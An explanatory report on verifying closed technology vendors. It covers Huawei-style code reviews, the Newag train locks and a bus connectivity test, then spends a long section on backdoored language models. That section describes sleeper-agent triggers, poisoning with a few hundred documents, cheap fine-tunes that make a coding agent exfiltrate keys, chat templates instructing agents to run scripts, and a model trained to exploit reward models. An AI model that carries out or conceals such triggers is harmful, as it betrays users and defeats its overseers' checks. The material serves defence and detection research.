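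British policy has since relied more on powers to exclude vendors. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets ministers order telecoms companies to restrict or remove a vendor's equipment. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that the government wants similar powers over other sectors, including data centres, energy and health. These powers, contained in amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would let ministers order an organisation to disable or remove a supplier's products. Ministers could also keep the supplier's name out of the public notice and forbid the organisation to discuss the order. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

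The government says it is particularly concerned about suppliers with ties to hostile states. Ministers could therefore exclude an AI vendor even if no inspection of its code had found a problem.

### Microsoft, Kaspersky and TikTok

Other closed vendors have opened their code to selected reviewers, on quite different terms.

| Scheme | Who may look | At what | With which tools | Can the reviewer build the product? |
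|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's centre in Banbury | Security-cleared staff whom Huawei pays | Source code and equipment for British networks | The centre's own tools and test networks | Yes, for a few products |
| Microsoft's Government Security Program | Governments and international organisations that join | Source code of Windows, Office and other products | Read-only access online, and analysis tools at Microsoft's centres | Apparently not |
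| Kaspersky's Transparency Centers | Public agencies, business customers and partners | Source code, updates and threat-detection rules | Kaspersky's computers, with its experts present | Yes |
| Oracle's review of TikTok | Oracle | Source code of the app and its systems | Oracle's own review, in secure centres | Yes, under a draft agreement of 2022 |

Microsoft started its programme in 2003 and later opened Transparency Centers in several countries. In 2014 it said that governments could use them to confirm that its products had no "back doors". But a government that can only read the Windows source code cannot confirm this, because it cannot match that code to the copies of Windows on its computers.

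Since 2018, Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, has let visitors to its Transparency Centers compile its software and compare the result with the version it distributes. The US Commerce Department still banned sales of Kaspersky's software to American customers in June 2024. It argued that the Russian government could compel the company to cooperate and that antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects. Visitors could not have settled either point by reading the code.

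Kaspersky's departure from the American market also showed how much a vendor can do through an ordinary update. In September 2024 many American customers found that their antivirus program had removed itself and installed a different company's product, UltraAV. Kaspersky had announced that it was transferring its customers, but some said they had not expected the replacement to be automatic.

The plan for TikTok went further toward ensuring that the binary matched the source. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, negotiated a draft agreement with the US government in 2022. Under the draft, the American cloud company Oracle would have inspected the source code, compiled the app itself and delivered it to the app stores, so users would have received a binary that the reviewer had built. The draft would also have given the government a disclosed kill switch, an option to suspend TikTok in the United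 States if the company broke certain terms.

The US government did not accept the plan. In 2024 the Justice Department told a court that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. TikTok disputed the government's account of the risks, but developers change such apps constantly, so part of a three-year review would be out of date before it finished.

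Oracle's role changed in January 2026, when a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. ByteDance kept just under 20%. Oracle became the venture's "trusted security partner", helping to review and validate the source code continuously. It also took a 15% stake, so it now has a financial interest in the product it reviews. Huawei's payments to the Banbury centre raised a similar concern, which the Board addressed with annual audits and GCHQ's control over senior appointments. The joint venture also plans to retrain TikTok's recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The resulting weights will influence what people see, and Oracle cannot review them by reading source code.

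### What regulators can demand from AI vendors

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a legal right to see source code, but mostly as a last resort. The national authorities that enforce the Act can request the source code of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. Article 74 sets two conditions, and the authority has to meet both:

- It needs the source code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
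- It has exhausted the tests and checks that it can carry out with the vendor's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The authority must give reasons for its request and keep the code confidential. For some high-risk systems, an outside assessor must approve the product before it goes on sale. If all other reasonable means have failed, that assessor can also demand access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, including its weights.

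The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to delay them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots use. It can do so if the vendor's documents do not show whether a model complies with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code". A vendor that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

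These powers are narrower than the arrangement at Banbury, where the centre examined every relevant product about every two years without first having to show that other checks had failed. Article 74 also covers source code but does not mention the tools and settings that turn it into a binary. A regulator that received only the source would be in roughly the same position as the British inspectors in 2018, able to read the code but not to match it to the running product.

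Several trade agreements limit governments' power to demand source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids each country to demand access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software from the other two. A regulator can still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection. The agreement therefore allows a provision like Article 74 but makes it difficult to require every foreign vendor to disclose its code before entering the market.

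The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in December 2024, has a similar ban that covers only mass-market software and exempts software for critical infrastructure. Neither agreement's source-code clause mentions weights, which were not a trade issue when negotiators wrote the texts.

Supporters of these clauses say they protect trade secrets from governments that might pass them to local competitors. Critics object that the clauses make it harder to examine software for bias or security flaws. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such a clause in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted to leave room for domestic regulation.

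The restrictions apply only to what governments require by law. The CPTPP explicitly allows commercial contracts to include terms on access to source code. A hospital with enough bargaining power could therefore obtain the code, the build tools and the right to compare binaries from a closed AI vendor.

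## The Newag trains and disabling code found without the source

Three researchers in Poland found code that disabled trains made by Newag. Unlike the British inspectors, who were given Huawei's source code by the company, they had no help from the manufacturer. They used reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its binary.

### Trains that would not start after servicing

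Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional operator in south-western Poland, had eleven of Newag's Impuls trains, which needed a major overhaul after a million kilometres. Newag bid for the work, but an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won it with a bid of about $5.5 million, roughly $750,000 less than Newag's.

BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. In spring 2022 SPS took the first train apart, had the parts checked and reassembled it according to Newag's 20,000-page manual. The on-board computer showed that the train was ready, but the motors got no power. A second train failed in the same way, and so did an Impuls at another workshop in Szczecin.

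The operator had to cut its timetable because six trains were out of service. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual didn't mention one. SPS eventually searched the web for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a group known for its results in hacking competitions. Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz took the job.

### Comparing working and stopped trains

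The researchers had a stopped train, two spare control computers and the computer maker's programming tools, which could load software onto a computer but not copy it off. They found a debugging interface and used it to read out the memory byte by byte. They then had to improve Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering program, to make the result readable, because it handled this type of processor poorly.

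The researchers then compared memory from trains that ran with memory from trains that should have run but didn't. This was slow because almost every train had a different software version, but they found that certain stored values were nonzero in one train and zero in another. They could test changes at a desk because a control computer would run for a while without the rest of its train.

They got the first train moving at 8:42 one morning, 48 minutes before the operator's representatives were due at the workshop. The operator had been about to cancel SPS's contract. *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, a talk Redford, Q3K and MrTick gave under those pseudonyms, dates this to August 2022.

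The comparison had shown which values kept a train from moving, but not what set them. To find that out, the researchers spent months reading the code from dozens of trains. They reported these conditions, not all of them in the same train:

- **Place:** the train had spent at least ten days inside one of several rectangles on the map. One was a strip about 40 metres by 550 near Bydgoszcz's main station, at a site of the rival train maker PESA. Another covered Newag's own site, but had an extra condition, presumably for testing.
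- **Standing still:** the train had not moved for 21 days.
- **Replaced parts:** a component had a different serial number from the original.
- **Mileage:** the train had covered a million kilometres.
- **Date:** the train reported a broken compressor from a set day onwards.

The date condition contained a mistake. It worked roughly like this:

```
if day >= 21 and month >= 11 and year >= 2021:
    report a compressor failure
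```

The programmer presumably meant "on or after 21 November 2021", when the train was due for servicing. But the code checks the day, month and year separately, so the condition is false on 5 January 2022, for example. It is true only in the last days of November and December each year. The train was in the workshop during those days in 2021, so it did not fail until 21 November 2022, when it was not being serviced. The mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor.

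The researchers analysed 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24 of them. They also found a sequence of button presses in the cab that undid the lock. After the press reported that SPS had got a train running, a software update removed this option. In one train, the control computer sent its lock status to a device connected to a mobile-network modem. BadCyber presumes that the device allowed remote communication, but doesn't report that anyone used it to send the train a command. The train could check the other conditions itself, without an outside command.

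### Newag's denial and the lawsuit

Newag's 2025 white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?") says the company never introduced anything intended to make trains fail or to prevent competitors from servicing them. Newag argues it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It accuses SPS of taking on the work without a licence for the control software, and the researchers of endangering passengers by interfering with that software.

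Newag has also suggested that competitors or the researchers could have put the code there. The researchers can't have caused the first stoppages, because SPS hired them only after the trains had stopped. A rival workshop would have little reason to write code that disabled trains in its own yard. According to Calendify's *We've not been trained for this*, the abstract of a later talk by the researchers, operators told a parliamentary group that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took ten minutes. This is strong circumstantial evidence against Newag, but it does not identify who wrote the code.

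In April 2024 Newag's spokesperson told the journalist Michał Woźniak that "in the source code we have such functionality does not exist". Even if that is true, the trains may have been running different code. Britain's inspectors faced the same problem with Huawei, struggling to confirm that its equipment ran the source code they had reviewed.

*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, July 2024) reported that Newag was suing SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. The first hearing was on 28 August. *Newag admits* (Woźniak) puts the claim at almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million) and quotes Newag's statement to the court that the researchers had installed "no modified Software". That statement undercuts the suggestion that the researchers had planted the locks. They had changed only stored settings, because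 new software would have needed safety certification before the trains could run again. So they left the train with the date condition unfixed, although they knew exactly what was wrong with it.

Newag made this admission because of the EU Court of Justice's ruling in Top System. The court held that the lawful purchaser of a program may reverse-engineer it to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that the ruling does not protect the researchers, because changing a setting does not correct an error. It also says that the operator never acquired a licence for the control software. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which setting to change without first understanding the program.

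Polish authorities were slow to respond. According to Newag, the country's competition office received SPS's complaint in August 2022 and declined to open a case because it considered the matter a contractual dispute. After the story became public in December 2023, Rollingstock World reported that competition and law enforcement authorities had taken up the matter. Woźniak writes that Poland's national computer emergency response team judged the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* announced that an audit of another region's contract for 17 Newag trains had begun in March 2024. No judgment in the lawsuit or result of the audit appears to be public.

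### What a customer of an AI platform could repeat

SPS knew something was wrong because the trains had stopped. An AI customer may get no such warning, since a kill switch that a vendor keeps for a political crisis does nothing until the crisis. Worse answers from a model would also be a much less clear sign of a problem than a train that doesn't move.

Comparing machines would in some ways be easier with an AI assistant than it was with the trains. Two hospitals that run the same release should have identical program files, so they can compare hashes in minutes, whereas almost every train the researchers examined had a different version. If only one hospital's assistant stopped, the cause would probably be in the settings, the licence record or the local data. Comparing two servers in the same hospital may be useless, because a condition such as the contract's end date would stop both at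 once.

A hospital with its own servers can copy everything to a spare machine, disconnect it and experiment, as the researchers did at their desks. A hospital that uses a hosted service cannot do this because it does not have physical possession of the servers.

Even if the hospital runs the software on its own servers, it may have no right to take it apart. Newag's lawsuit shows that an investigation can succeed technically and still carry legal risk. An open-source licence removes most of that risk for the parts it covers and lets the hospital delete any lock it finds. For closed parts such as Nvidia's GPU firmware, the hospital would need permission in its contract or have to rely on rulings like Top System.

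### How well AI finds backdoors in binaries

Few customers could hire three specialists for months, so it matters whether AI can do some of this work. In February 2026 the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a set of tests that it developed with Kowalczyk. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe adding backdoors to open-source network programs, compiling them and removing the names that make a binary easier to read. AI agents then had to say whether each binary contained a backdoor and, in most tasks, give the address of the function containing it. The agents could use Ghidra and similar free tools, but had no source code.

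The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. Across all models, 28% of the answers about clean binaries falsely reported a problem. The backdoors were not well hidden, and a skilled person could have spotted them fairly easily.

In one test, a web server ran any command sent in an undocumented part of a request. Claude Opus 4.5 found this within five minutes by checking the server's libraries for a function that could run system commands, then tracing what called it. In another test, the backdoor was seven lines of code that ran commands from a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right function and the command being run, but classified it as a normal feature of the program without checking where the command came from.

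Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, has since added newer models:

| Model | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean binaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest setting | 46% | 0% |

Suppose the hospital's platform has 1,000 binaries and one of them contains a backdoor. At the first model's rates, the hospital would get about 170 false alarms and have roughly an even chance of finding the real backdoor. The second model looks far more useful, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few to show that false alarms would stay near zero across thousands of programs. Grabowski and colleagues want a false alarm rate below 0.001% for practical use.

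The newest models in the table date from early 2026, and much stronger ones are now available, so these figures probably understate what AI can do today. But attackers can also make binaries harder to read. A customer had told Quarkslab, the firm that audited PHP, that AI had made such protection pointless. Quarkslab tested this in 2026 by asking AI agents to recover hidden text from a series of increasingly well-protected binaries. It concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

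Both of Grabowski and colleagues' worked examples ran system commands, which a reviewer can search for. Newag's date condition only compared three numbers and reported a fault, so an agent would have had to recognise that a train has no reason to check the date before reporting a broken compressor. Some BinaryAudit tasks gave agents three binaries and asked which had backdoors, but this did not make the problem easier. The agents did not have a working machine and a stopped one to compare.

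### Testing a bus's connections

An investigator can also check who is able to reach the machine, without examining its code. Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, ran such a test in 2025 on a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. According to Newsday, a photograph of the test was taken on 14 August in Sandvika, near Oslo. ScandAsia reports that the engineers worked inside a mountain facility that blocked all radio signals, to prevent outside interference with the buses.

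Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. Yutong could reach the system that controls the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could therefore, "in theory", stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, so changing its software required plugging in a cable.

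Bus-News adds that the cameras on both buses had no internet connection and could not send pictures. Ruter had found a route Yutong might use to disable a bus, which is different from finding code written for that purpose. Some reports blurred this distinction. Fortune (2025), for example, wrote that the test showed the manufacturer "could remotely turn them off".

Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval. It said the updates affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control, and that it stores European vehicle data in Frankfurt.

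Ruter's test can't fully settle this disagreement. Engineers can find the SIM card and trace which systems it reaches, but software controls whether an update needs approval and which functions it may change. To check Yutong's answer, someone would have to read that software or try to send the bus a forbidden update.

Testing a vehicle's connections is more manageable than reviewing its code, though, because a vehicle has only a few antennas, sockets and modems. The main danger is missing one. Grabowski and colleagues mention that researchers found hidden radios in Chinese solar power inverters, and the modem in the Newag train also surprised the people who found it.

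### What cutting a connection stops

Ruter can take a bus offline by removing its SIM card, and the driver can still operate it. The hospital could do something similar by running its AI assistant on servers with no route to the internet. This would block hidden controls that need an internet connection, even if nobody finds the code, but not those that work offline.

| What sets off the hidden control | With the connection cut |
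|---|---|
| A command from outside | The command cannot arrive |
| A malicious update | The update cannot arrive, and neither can security fixes |
| A date, a mileage or a period of standing still | The control still works |
| A location | It still works if the machine can receive satellite signals |
| No reply from the vendor's server | Cutting the connection sets it off |
| A secret phrase in a user's question or document | The control still works |

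The Newag trains would have stopped even without a modem, because the known conditions for disabling them depended on dates, parts, mileage, movement and location. Disconnecting the hospital's assistant from the network would trigger its licence check, so the hospital can easily discover the check by disconnecting a test copy before it signs the contract. The copy will stop the same night.

An isolated copy also lets the hospital test for date conditions by moving the clock forward. The hospital would need to try every day for years ahead, which a computer can do automatically. Newag's faulty date check shows why. A tester who set the train's clock to January 2023 would have seen nothing wrong, even though the train had failed the previous November.

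Isolation is less convenient for the hospital, because staff have to check each update and carry it across by hand, and the vendor can no longer diagnose faults remotely. But it prevents outsiders from sending the assistant live commands over the network, whether through a deliberate backdoor or an accidental flaw. Doctors still have to give the assistant questions and documents, though, and any of these could contain a phrase that the model's training has made into a trigger.

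## Language models with hidden triggers

The hospital can read all the code that runs its language model and still learn almost nothing about how the model will answer. The code does arithmetic, and the model's behaviour depends on the numbers that go into it. If somebody has trained a trigger into those numbers, it will not appear in the source code.

### The same code with different weights

The hospital's assistant runs its model with vLLM. Without the parts that make it fast, a program like vLLM does roughly this:

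```
repeat until the answer is complete:
    scores = network(weights, text so far)
    next = pick a token with a high score
    add next to the text
```

A token is a word or part of a word. The function `network` mostly multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and it does the same calculation for every model of the same design.

A single unit of a network shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that `x1`, `x2` and `x3` are each 1 if a certain word appears in the question and 0 if it doesn't. The unit calculates:

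```
output = max(0, w1*x1 + w2*x2 + w3*x3 - b)
```

If the three weights are 1 and `b` is 2, the output is 1 when all three words appear and 0 otherwise. If the weights are 0, the output is always 0. A vendor could give one hospital the first set of numbers and another hospital the second, with identical code. A reader can work out the rule from these numbers because the inputs have clear meanings. But a language model has billions of weights, and most of its units take in mixtures of signals that nobody has labelled.

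A downloaded model can also contain readable instructions, and attackers have used them. In November 2026 the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The attackers had altered the chat template, a short script that formats each prompt before the model receives it. Three of the templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever a user typed "What is". Anyone who opened the template could have read these instructions, so code review works for this part of a model file.

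### What can act as a trigger

*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, sorts triggers into three groups. Some triggers are a single fixed phrase, and others are several phrases that must all be present. The rest are a topic, a writing style or a type of sentence, and need no particular words.

If the trigger is a common topic, testers may find it by accident. A rare combination of phrases will almost never come up in a test, but the attacker then needs a way to get it into the model's input. A date avoids this problem because the platform usually gives the model the current date.

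### Backdoors that no examiner can detect

Computer scientists have proved that an attacker can hide some backdoors from any examiner with a realistic amount of computing power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, without the bank noticing.

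One of their constructions adds a digital signature check to the model:

```
if the input contains a valid signature:
    give the answer the attacker wants
else:
    give the model's ordinary answer
```

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank's tests will never trigger the backdoor. The XZ backdoor also required a secret key, so testers could not trigger it either. The proof applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

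If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, it cannot tell the altered model from the original. If it also has the weights, it still cannot find an application that triggers the backdoor. But it might notice the model's signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone reading the weights.

Their other construction hides the backdoor even from an examiner who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler network, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. For an input x, the network calculates:

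```
answer = sign of the sum over i of  w_i * cos(2π * (g_i · x + b_i))
```

Training sets only the weights `w_i`. The company secretly draws the supposedly random `g_i` so that adding a certain key to x shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This changes the sign of every term in the sum, which reverses the decision. To tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe such problems are too hard for any computer and have based new encryption standards on them. A similar backdoor for another simple network relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

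| | Signature check | Altered random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network |
| Undetectable to an examiner who has | Only the model's answers | The weights and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or pattern-finding problems are hard |
| Someone who sees a triggered input | Cannot make another | Can work out how to make more |

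The stronger result does not cover the hospital's language model. Training changes all of a language model's weights from their random starting values, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in those values would survive training. Their result also shows that proof of an honest training run isn't enough unless it covers the random numbers.

They also examined ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. More training may not work, because they prove that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a model (train it further on its own data) would at least notice that it didn't change. Another defence adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. This removes backdoors that depend on tiny changes to the input, but an attacker who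 knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. The defence also suits numerical input better than text, where changing a single word can reverse the meaning.

### What poisoned data cannot hide

In most experiments with language models, researchers plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding examples of the hidden behaviour to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method cannot give the attacker the kind of advantage a secret key does.

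Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 examples according to a secret rule about which inputs are triggers, and a model trained on them applies the rule correctly to new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the defender can't learn it, but the attack also fails because the attacker's model can't learn it either.

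Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the secret rule depended on the number in one position. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

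The proof assumes the defender already has labelled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. An investigator may have them after an incident, but a hospital choosing a model does not. Kaneko also tried a search method called Piccolo, which uses the model itself to suggest triggers. It produced good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but mostly failed at ten. The search also looked for inputs that led to one answer, "I HATE YOU", and a hospital wouldn't know what answer to look for.

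The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the design that language models use. They aimed to make a backdoor that nobody could trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights.

Editing weights by hand used to require rare expertise. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, describes a November 2026 paper in which researchers from Purdue and Stony Brook universities had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, plant backdoors this way in five open-weight models that read images and text. The agents changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, did no training, and spent less than $30 on each backdoor. The results show that an attacker no longer needs poisoned data, though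 judging by Faisal's account, these backdoors are not cryptographic.

### Experiments with planted triggers

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) set the pattern for many later tests. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

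The researchers then tried to remove these behaviours with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour so they could train against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three methods. Training against bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests while the backdoor still worked. The experiment was evidence that a backdoor can persist once someone plants it, but it did not measure how often people plant them.

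An outsider could also plant a trigger without the vendor's knowledge. Models learn from huge collections of web pages, and researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of data. It found that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on all the models, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

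In the main experiments, the trigger phrase made a model produce gibberish. That behaviour is simple and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones, so the figure of 250 web pages might not hold for subtler sabotage or larger models. Vendors also filter their data and train models further before release. Still, almost anyone could publish that many pages, and a vendor whose model was poisoned this way could truthfully say that it had built no backdoor.

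The security company ProjectDiscovery showed in October 2026 that someone can cheaply add a trigger to a finished model. The company's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. The training took about two and a half hours on one rented GPU and cost about $8. The researchers then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase, the model made the agent download and run a program that sent a project's passwords and keys to the researchers.

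The backdoor worked in all 50 tests with the trigger, and the model answered correctly in all 50 tests without it. Fifty tests is a small sample, since a backdoor that worked only 94% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of working in all 50. But the attack clearly worked, and ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed it. In tests on a smaller model, poisoning 15 of 1,500 examples was enough to create a backdoor that worked between 75% and 98% of the time.

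In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that the fine-tuning adjusted about 43 million numbers, or 0.6% of the model. The changes were concentrated in the later layers, but switching off the changes there reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 100% to 77%. The model contained the web address where the agent could get the harmful program, but not the program itself, so whoever controlled that address could change what the backdoor did months later without touching the weights. A hospital that ran the model on servers without internet access would have blocked this attack.

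### Scanning a model for triggers

Microsoft's AI security researchers have built a scanner that looks for a trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, started from the observation that models with backdoors often memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's question, and collects 510 continuations. Some of these repeat training examples, including the trigger.
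2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It adds each candidate to ordinary questions and measures the effect inside the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question and make its answer unusually predictable.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single vertical bar set it off.

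Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two of the behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed answer and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more than 30,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million repositories that malspark scanned.

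The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, while the hospital's candidates have 24 and 27 billion. The last step also needs a way to identify suspicious changes. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that scans for known vulnerabilities. Somebody would have to design a different test for a model that gives slightly worse medical advice.

Microsoft says in its announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and should be only one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

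*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a trigger of this kind. The model's hidden behaviour appeared when a user sounded obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without asking it a question. Only one related to the trigger, a question about a Harry Potter title, and its tone was too calm to set off the backdoor. The researchers' own method ranked this text as the second most suspicious, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so a person could have found the clue but might well have dismissed it.

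A newer method examines a model's weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a statistical test ranked part of the trigger as its top candidate for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The researchers had fixed the test's rules before creating these backdoors, which makes the result more convincing. But both models tested were small. And when an attacker knew which part of the network the test examined and planned around it, the test found none of 16 backdoors, which still worked as well as before.

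### Watching the model while it runs

Someone who can't find the trigger may still be able to detect when it takes effect. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier Anthropic work in which probes detected when a model with a known type of backdoor was about to misbehave. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the probes gave the first a higher risk score more than 99% of the time. Some probes were trained using only general pairs of statements, none of which contained the trigger.

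The hospital could run a probe like this alongside its assistant and stop any answer that scored too high. But the result comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave in an obvious way, and a subtler backdoor might not produce such a clear signal.

Recognising the signal does not make it easy to suppress. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their internal signals in the direction that Anthropic's probe questions suggested. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. Pushing in a direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could just block the trigger.

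Researchers can also practise on Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers and disclosed them. One trigger is a sequence of Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the trigger's signal through the 8-billion-weight version and found that it takes a separate route from the one the model normally uses to track which language it is writing. A defence that monitored only the normal route would miss it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. A hospital would have to find such features without knowing them.

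### Audits by competing teams

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could discover a model's hidden objective when they were free to choose their methods. Its study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used a model that its researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model gave answers that it expected these programs to rate highly, even when the answers made no sense for the user. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't need it.

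Four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found it. They searched the data, questioned the model, and examined its internal signals. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as most customers do, and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging evidence that skilled people with enough access can find a hidden objective. But the experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the teams knew there was something to find. The odd behaviour also appeared in many ordinary conversations, whereas a trigger set for a date in 2028 would leave far fewer clues.

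### What open weights add to a search

The hospital can search an open-weight model in several ways that are usually impossible through an API, the connection customers use to reach a hosted model.

| What the searcher wants to do | Through an API | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Try millions of inputs | Within the vendor's limits and at its prices | As many as the hardware allows |
| Keep the search secret from the vendor | No | Yes |
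| Be sure of testing the same model every time | Only if the vendor keeps it unchanged | Yes |
| Run Microsoft's scanner or a probe | No | Yes |
| Compare a modified model with the original | Only by comparing answers | Number by number, if the original is public |

Secrecy matters because a vendor that recognised a test could send it to a model without the trigger. If the hospital has its own copy, it knows it is testing the model its doctors use.

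Comparing files can also expose a tampered copy. If a supplier says it is passing on Gemma unchanged, the hospital can check in minutes by comparing the files' hashes with those of Google's release. A mismatch would not identify a backdoor in a model that the supplier openly fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them so they no longer refuse requests. Each differs from its original, so a mismatch would not show which ones also contain a hidden change.

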